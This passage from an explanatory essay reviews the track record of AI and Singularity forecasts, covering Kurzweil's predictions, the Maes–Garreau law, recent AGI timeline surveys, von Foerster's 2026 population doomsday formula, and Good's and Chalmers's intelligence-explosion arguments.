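Kurzweil repeated both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and Wagh's 2026 article still gives 2045 as his date.

### Were early forecasters as rash as people remember?

Some early AI forecasts were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But one of the most quoted failures, Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, is poor evidence of overoptimism. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

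The other example is a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald", so his accuracy is open to doubt.

A 1972 survey gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes that these people don't seem especially optimistic, and that almost three quarters of their forecasts could still have come true when it was written. The first two groups, about 59% of the sample, have since turned out to be wrong, unless one accepts that machines reached the adult human level by 2022. The 42% who expected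 a longer wait could still be right.

### Do forecasters choose dates just before their own deaths?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected the names of people who had publicly predicted mind uploading. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted each person's predicted date against the year that person would turn 70, and the dates matched. The forecasters apparently expected the technology to arrive late in their lives, but in time to save them.

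Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, most favourable predictions about a future technology fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime. FM-2030 would have turned 100 in his chosen year, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045 if he lives that long. Adams doesn't fit, since he was 71 when he made a forecast for 2025. Anyone can collect examples on either side, so testing the claim requires a larger sample.

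*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one date. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median when several experts had answered. If somebody predicted only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

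For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that date with the predicted arrival of AI. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over a sixty-year period, 17% would have fallen in that ten-year band, so the excess is small. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that their data do not support the law.

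Their result is good evidence against a general habit among people who predict AI. It is weaker evidence about Maes's original group, who were predicting an escape from their own deaths and so had a stronger reason to want it soon. The test also relied on ordinary estimates of lifespan. A transhumanist of 60 who expects medicine to keep him alive until 120 might choose a date forty years away and consider it within his lifetime, while the researchers would count it as falling after his death.

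The same data better fit another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They inferred that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting AI.

That inference rested on a mistake. As Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), the researchers seem to have misread a column in their spreadsheet that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala and Armstrong acknowledged the error.

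AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new count by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers, and 13% among everybody else. So AGI researchers and futurists seem the most likely to choose a date about twenty years away. This may be because optimists choose such work, because the work makes them optimistic, or because they know more than outsiders, but the counts don't show which.

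Even the corrected data come from a narrow circle. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close network of futurists from the 1990s, and people one transhumanist interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded had assembled the collection, and contractors from different social networks might have found rather different forecasts.

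### How well has Kurzweil done?

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, so outsiders can check his record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives a practical reason to do so: his businesses depend on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course.

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. In his own review, he judged 127 of its 147 predictions for that year correct, or 86%. He added that even those he had marked wrong "were not all wrong".

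Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the same book and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the text into 172 predictions, and nine people rated as many as they wished as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Of their answers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

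Slightly more than 10% of the answers were "cannot decide", which assessors could choose when a prediction was too vague to judge. Without those answers, Kurzweil's score is about 48% from the first group and 34% from the second, both still well below the 86% he gave himself.

The score also depends on how a marker divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, giving Kurzweil one success out of two. A marker who treated the sentence as a single prediction about new roads would probably have given him none. Scores also differed because people interpreted ordinary words such as "computer" differently. Kurzweil counted more things as separate computers than some readers did, so he could more easily say that people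 typically owned several.

The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the rounded totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality or physical contact at a distance. Kurzweil had expected a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available, and phone calls to project realistic three-dimensional images of the caller.

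The best-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Making it took little knowledge of technology, although some of Kurzweil's readers in 1999 did expect a more utopian future. The second-best-rated prediction, which was more impressive, was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did.

Vague wording also made some of these predictions hard to rate. Volunteers most often answered "cannot decide" on the statement that scientists now "fully recognized" the brain's many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. Scientists already knew much of this in 1999, so it is hard to say what would have counted as the prediction coming true. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing would be so widespread that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem, possibly because some pictured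 a wealthy university and others a poor village.

A score of 42% isn't necessarily bad. A forecaster could score 100% by predicting only obvious things, and nobody asked other writers in 1999 to describe 2009 in the same detail, so there are no comparable scores. Kurzweil's predictions also depend on one another, so one wrong assumption about displays can produce several wrong predictions about telephones, classrooms and offices. Armstrong judged him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems fair.

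Some readers of these results suggested that Kurzweil predicts the right events but expects them too early. If he is consistently ten years early, his Singularity comes in 2055, when he would be 107. If things take twice as long as he expects, the forty years from 2005 to 2045 become eighty and the date is 2085. His mistakes don't fit either rule neatly. One reader noticed that his software predictions had done much better than those about hardware and biology, which makes AI by 2029 more plausible than defeating ageing by 2032.

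### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Current forecasts differ partly because forecasters predict different things. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, runs two popular questions about AGI. On 26 July 2026, its forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. A system qualifies if it can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer a difficult set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", the forecast was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions in many subjects, write difficult programs, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

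The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions.

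Those years are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. If one person gave both answers, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so AGI would become more likely than not only after 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, concentrates on when AI will take over AI research. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, machines surpass the best human programmers early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The team presented this as one plausible course of events, and its members' central estimates were later. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-author Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can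 complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the tasks would become six to eight times as long in a year. This trend is measured on test problems and may not carry over to a research laboratory.

All three forecasts bear on human-level machines, the second step of the Singularity forecast, but none of them can date the later steps. Metaculus would settle its second question once a machine had passed four tests, even if progress then continued at its old pace. The institute's definition excludes most physical work, so a society could meet it while its building sites and hospital wards looked much as they do now. *AI 2027* comes nearest to forecasting the full Singularity because it continues to superintelligence, but it gets there by assuming that automated research speeds up enormously, which many forecasters doubt.

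Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI now looks less eccentric. When he named it in 1999, it was much earlier than most AI researchers expected, but a large public forecast now puts weakly general AI slightly before 2029. That is a reason to give him credit on AGI, even though his predictions about virtual reality did badly. The forecast lends much less support to his 2045 date for the Singularity.

### What a missed date proves

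A forecast fails if its date passes without the event, but the event may still happen later. Simon's chess forecast had failed by 1967, yet it would have been wrong to conclude that no computer would ever beat the world champion. It would also have been a mistake to accept a new ten-year forecast from him without asking what had changed.

A run of failed forecasts should make you more doubtful that superintelligence will arrive at all, but slightly raise the chance you give to its arriving soon. Suppose that in 1965 you gave a 50% chance that it would arrive during the next hundred years, spread evenly at 5% per decade, and a 50% chance that it would not. After six decades without it, only 20 of the original 50 percentage points for arrival remain, against the same 50 for non-arrival, so the chance that it comes by 2065 has fallen to 20/70, or about 29%. The chance for the next decade, however,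 has risen from 5% to 5/70, or about 7%. This calculation leaves out everything learned from the machines built since 1965, which by 2026 is a great deal.

Missed dates are evidence mainly against the method that produced them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work from progress that needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long the first will take. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because they can't predict when the insight will come. Many AI forecasters assumed that intelligence would follow once computers were as powerful as brains, without explaining why the remaining work would need no new ideas. Moravec's success with hardware shows that a forecaster can predict computing power well and still be wrong about when intelligence will follow.

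Forecasters also improve when they quickly find out whether they were right. Good had almost nothing to check his guesses against, because no machine of his time came close to the abilities he predicted. Forecasters in 2026 can test their expectations against new AI systems every few months, which should make their dates for the next few years more accurate than his. But they have no more feedback than he had on what happens after machines surpass people.

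## The argument from accelerating technology

Kurzweil gets his dates for the Singularity by extending curves of past technological progress. If his law of accelerating returns holds, the Singularity will follow, without a lucky breakthrough, from a trend that had already lasted about a century when he described it.

### The law and its premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, through several different technologies.
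2. It has grown this way because each technology helps engineers to build the next.
3. When one technology reaches its limit, another takes over and the growth continues.
4. Enough computing, together with a working model of the human brain, will produce machine intelligence.

As evidence of the growth, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 calculators and computers. The machines range from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, to integrated circuits. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling time was shrinking, he describes the growth as "double exponential". Moore's law, the observation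 that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these five technologies.

In a simple model of why this should happen, the power of computers is proportional to what engineers know about building them, and engineers gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers. Suppose a year's work with today's machines adds 10% to that knowledge. Next year's machines will be 10% more powerful, and a year's work with them will add 10% to the larger total, so growth continues at 10% a year. If the world also spends exponentially more on computing, the percentage itself rises, which gives the double exponential.

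Advances in computing do help produce further advances. Kurzweil pointed out in a statement of his law of accelerating returns for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper, while later computers worked out many details of their successors. But his model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, and economists have found fields in which each advance takes more research than the last.

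Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Engineers would then build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes. Computing had already moved from one technology to another four times, and he saw no reason the next change should fail.

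Ray Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Extrapolating the trend in computing power per dollar, he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. He expected the software to come from scientists scanning brains in ever finer detail and copying their design.

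These premises concern computing, but Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 pace would take 25 years. Ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. The arithmetic is correct, but progress in technology as a whole has no unit comparable to calculations per second in computing. Nobody has a way to measure how many "years of progress" separate penicillin from the mobile phone.

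### How he gets to 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil projects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A year's spending would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he takes to be the combined capacity of all living human brains, using a lower estimate of 10¹⁶ for each brain. From then on, people would buy at least that much capacity every year.

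He does not count this as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's computing purchases to provide a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He thinks this expansion is large enough to transform human life, so he dates the Singularity to 2045.

AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why reaching a billion times human capacity should cause a profound disruption if matching human capacity a decade earlier did not. The choice of threshold changes the date, since the same curve reaches a million times human capacity around 2040. Kurzweil's appendix also gives a slightly later schedule for the hardware, with $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049.

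The software has no comparable schedule. Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that understanding followed closely behind the data. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm with just 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't fully simulate its behavior. More data evidently doesn't bring understanding at the same rate. But AI companies have since built systems that write programs and prove theorems, mainly by training networks with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Kurzweil was right about how much computing would matter, though brain scanning, the route he thought most promising, contributed little to these systems.

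Kurzweil also expects brains to merge with AI by 2045, but that doesn't follow from this calculation, which only compares quantities of hardware. It can't be used to predict when surgeons will be able to connect brains to AI.

### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Whether a growing quantity becomes infinite depends on its formula.

- **Exponential growth** has a constant percentage rate: x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting size, r the growth rate and t the time.
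- **Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that rises with size: x = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.
- **S-shaped growth** slows as it nears a ceiling. The simplest version, the logistic curve, is x = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint.

In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 50, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 5.

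| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | none | 3.8 |
| 200 | 54.6 | none | 4.9 |

Of the three curves (hyperbolic, exponential and S-curve), only the hyperbolic has a mathematical singularity. The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, and these intervals add up to only 50 years. After 25 years, the exponential and the S-curve are almost the same, so someone with only those years of data could not tell which curve the data followed.

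In his appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil shows that if knowledge W grows according to dW/dt = W^a, with a above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejects such formulas because matter and energy appear to be finite. He prefers the double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but has a finite value on every date. His Singularity is the period when growth looks nearly vertical to people living through it.

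An exponential curve has no natural turning point. The "knee" where it seems to shoot upwards moves to a later year if the vertical axis covers a larger range. Kurzweil therefore can't get 2045 from the shape of his curve and has to choose a threshold, such as a billion times human capacity.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the word "singularity" is defensible. In the comments under his post *The Singularity Is Far*, he replied to a reader's complaint about Kurzweil's mathematics that a literal singularity might follow if progress comes in bursts that keep getting shorter. Whether it would depends on how they shorten. If each technology lasts half as long as the one before (16 years, then 8, then 4), an endless succession of them fits into 32 years. But Kurzweil estimates that the time between major changes halves every decade, which would produce only a finite number of changes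 in any finite period. Aaronson doubted that the Singularity would come before 2045, or even 2300.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

One well-known forecast did use a formula that reaches infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

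They started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and grow faster. The authors let the growth rate rise with the size of the population and fitted the resulting formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

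N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. It typically deviated from the population estimates by only about 7%, and the margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years either way. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the predictions seemed to be converging on the true date.

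Von Foerster's forecast was not entirely serious. The chosen day, 13 November 2026, was his 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to make a point about rapid growth. The historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he had trained as a magician and never admitted the joke in his replies to critics. But the formula did fit real data, and its predictions held up well for more than thirty years.

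| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The population was ahead of the formula for much of this time. Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was also ahead at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to depart from the formula around 1993.

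The growth rate had peaked much earlier. In *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovene report, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates its all-time peak to the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. By 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The population was already so far above the curve that it stayed above it for more than another decade. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was accurate long after growth had stopped following the pattern it relied on.

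The main reason was that people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. People had not run out of food or room, and they continued to cooperate and invent, but the formula did not account for parents being able to choose how many children to have. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall.

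The close fit was also weaker evidence for the formula than it seemed. The authors noticed that the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko used estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found hyperbolic growth only from around 1700. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with doomsday around 2100 and a slightly different exponent also fits reasonably well. So even if population growth had remained hyperbolic, the data could not have fixed the date as precisely as the authors claimed.

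According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall makes a similar criticism. He says von Foerster's mathematics was valid, but that von Foerster treated a temporary demographic change as a universal law. Kurzweil's curve doesn't reach infinity, so his forecast can't fail in quite this way. But he too needs more than a good fit, because he has to show that whatever made computing cheaper for a century will continue to do so.

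### Could the whole succession level off?

The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural process that looks exponential is really the early part of an S-curve, which levels off as it nears a ceiling. An S-curve clearly separates from its matching exponential, by about 15%, when it reaches 13% of its ceiling. A process that still looks exponential may therefore have only about a sevenfold increase left. American oil production, for example, fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, but then grew more slowly than the exponential.

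Kurzweil's main reply is that individual technologies level off, but new ones keep replacing them. In his chapter of replies to critics, which Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints in part, he says that engineers put more effort into finding a replacement as they see a limit approaching. He also says the physical limits are extremely distant. By his estimate, a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second, which is 10¹⁶ times the power of all human brains combined.

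Modis answers that a series of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. This is possible, but his examples don't show when it would happen to computing. His own forecasts did rather badly:

- He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from its level around 2012. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had about 3 billion. By 2024 Nvidia was putting 104 billion on each of the two halves of its Blackwell chip, over thirty times as many, although doubling every two years would have given about 200 billion.
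- He put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans, and more than nine in ten now use it.
- He found that an S-curve fitted the history of American economic output three times better than an exponential did, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. In fact the economy added more real output in the following twelve years than in the previous twelve.

An S-curve can mislead forecasters as easily as an exponential can, because they have to estimate its ceiling, and early data provide very little evidence of where it is.

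The distant physical limits also support Kurzweil's argument less than he suggests, because progress can level off far below them. The speed of light would allow aircraft hundreds of thousands of times faster than Concorde, yet airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s because fuel is expensive and people dislike sonic booms. Four successful changes of technology are also a short record, and the fifth has only partly gone as Kurzweil expected. Manufacturers now stack memory cells in three dimensions, but nobody sells a general-purpose processor made of nanotubes.

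### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil also traces acceleration over a much longer period, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. Early life took billions of years to develop, later changes in body plan took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged over hundreds of thousands. The first stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop, while technologies now change within a few years.

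In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) asks whether Kurzweil has picked points that fit the curve he wants. Lanier argues that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions to "prove" that space exploration is coming to an end. He also plots American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and gay rights on a mock graph of moral progress. The dates get closer together and point to a singularity of universal love around 1969, which did not happen.

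The milestones in such lists tend to get closer together towards the present because people know recent events in more detail and can't yet tell which will matter. A man of 50, asked for the turning points of his life, may mention his schooling, his marriage, a new job two years ago and an argument last month. He would have produced a similar list at 30. A list of milestones is evidence of acceleration only if its author chose them by a rule that treats old and new events alike.

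Kurzweil has a good answer for computing because he measured it. He compares technology to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, companies and designs come and go while the overall price of computing falls smoothly. Lanier's objection therefore only slightly weakens the graph of 49 machines, but it greatly weakens the history of life and technology that Kurzweil builds around it.

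Lanier's other point is harder to answer. He sees computers getting bigger and faster, but doesn't think this means computer science is improving exponentially too. He compares this to dinosaurs growing larger in an evolutionary arms race. A dinosaur might have predicted that its descendants would be tall enough to touch the Moon. The trend was real, but it ended, and other animals later succeeded without being huge.

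### From computing to everything else

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that change in daily life is accelerating. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fall by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the development of computing and of reproductive technologies such as the contraceptive pill.

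Nordmann also chose his own milestones, and someone who has just moved her job, bank and friendships onto a smartphone might choose others. Child mortality is a stronger example because it can be measured. Once a country has cut child deaths by 80%, from 200 per thousand children to 40, saving every remaining child would prevent only a quarter as many deaths per thousand as the earlier progress did. More advanced technology can therefore improve people's lives less than earlier technology did.

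Kurzweil would reply that people notice exponential growth late. He says the public didn't notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in the 1980s, but did notice the same fourfold growth from 20 million to 80 million. This explains how people could overlook an acceleration, but it doesn't show that progress in medicine or transport is accelerating.

Nordmann mainly objects to applying one field's growth rate to another. Moore's law held for so long partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Nobody has such a plan for all of biology. A "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can use and must understand disease better before more measurements will help.

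Nordmann's example of brain implants has held up less well. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute to a computer by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts predicted that they would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann dismissed this because the method demanded intense concentration. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words per minute. This was three years after the predicted date and around half the speed of ordinary conversation, and the implants require brain surgery. Still, the researchers got around the old limit with a new method, much as Kurzweil says engineers do.

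Critics say that energy and transport change slowly because so much depends on existing equipment. Kurzweil partly concedes the point, replying that his law is specifically about information technologies, but that nanotechnology will bring rapid change to the rest. The argument that cheap computing will transform the physical world therefore depends on the same disputed molecular machines that he needs to conquer ageing.

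### What happened to the computing curve

Kurzweil's formula, now about a quarter of a century old, gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. In January of that year, Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card that can also run AI programs, at $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. By Nvidia's figures, the card performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations per second, about 1/500 of what the formula gives.

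A fairer comparison counts the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use, since Kurzweil's forecast assumed simple calculations of that kind. At its lowest precision, the card's advertised peak is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still about 15 times too few.

Even ordinary computing has still become some 40,000 times cheaper since 2000, when Kurzweil's formula starts at about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000. Exponential growth continued after the date he gave for the end of Moore's law, but not at the double-exponential rate he predicted. By the mid-2020s, his formula requires computing per dollar to double about every eleven months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by about 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years.

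Some of the recent improvement also comes from using less precise arithmetic. The RTX 4090, released in 2022 at $1,599, performed almost exactly as many ordinary calculations per dollar as its 2025 successor. At each card's lowest precision, the newer card performed about twice as many per dollar, but designers can't keep halving the number of digits. Memory became more expensive from late 2025, as AI data centres bought much of the supply.

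The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster, by Epoch's estimate four to five times a year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, over 1,500 times as many. This growth is faster than Kurzweil's curve, but cheaper chips explain only a small part of it. Companies bought far more chips and ran them for longer. Epoch and its collaborators estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was rising 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, a run costing $1 billion would cost about $6 trillion ten years later and $88 trillion after thirteen, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Kurzweil's model includes growing spending, and he was right that success would attract money, but spending growth must slow well before 2045.

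Kurzweil expected software to improve more slowly than hardware, but for language models it has improved faster. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This trend may be the best recent evidence for his general belief in accelerating progress, although his curve doesn't measure it.

Kurzweil's hardware calculation for 2045 no longer works. If computing per dollar continues to improve by 30% a year, a dollar will buy about 190 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025. Even counting the lowest-precision arithmetic, $1,000 will then buy around 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, more than 100 million times less than the 10²⁶ he required. Superintelligent machines could still arrive by 2045 if they need far less computing than he assumed, or if AI learns to design much better chips and programs.

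## The argument from machines that improve machines

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need Kurzweil's hardware curve, because it relies on machines designing better machines.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument of 1965 has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
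3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 compares the machine with its human designers, while step 4 needs a machine that can improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose the best machine that people can build scores 110 on some scale of intelligence. It designs machines better than people do, so it can build one that they couldn't, with a score of perhaps 115. The new machine is a better designer still, and its successor may reach 120.

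Chalmers sets out his own version with three levels of machine.

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two, so his conclusion doesn't imply a Singularity within a lifetime. The philosopher Prinz (2013) infers from this timetable that no one then alive would live to see AI++ unless medicine greatly extended lifespans. That is slightly too strong, because Chalmers also thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100.

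Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Programming and machine learning are better candidates, because programmers can improve almost any program or learning algorithm.

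The third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers observes that Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is one example from an unusual moment in history, when electronics had just made computers practical, so it can't show that the thesis holds for each successive machine.

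Chalmers says the argument would fail under any of these conditions:

- Human intelligence is already near the upper limit, or people are unable to build anything cleverer than themselves.
- Each improvement makes the next one smaller. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.
- The ability that improves doesn't bring others with it. Machines might become ever better at programming without becoming much better at science or at preventing wars.
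- A disaster, or a shortage of energy or money, interrupts the process.
- People, or the machines themselves, decide not to continue.

He considers the last of these the most likely. Some people are already resisting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

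### How long each doubling takes

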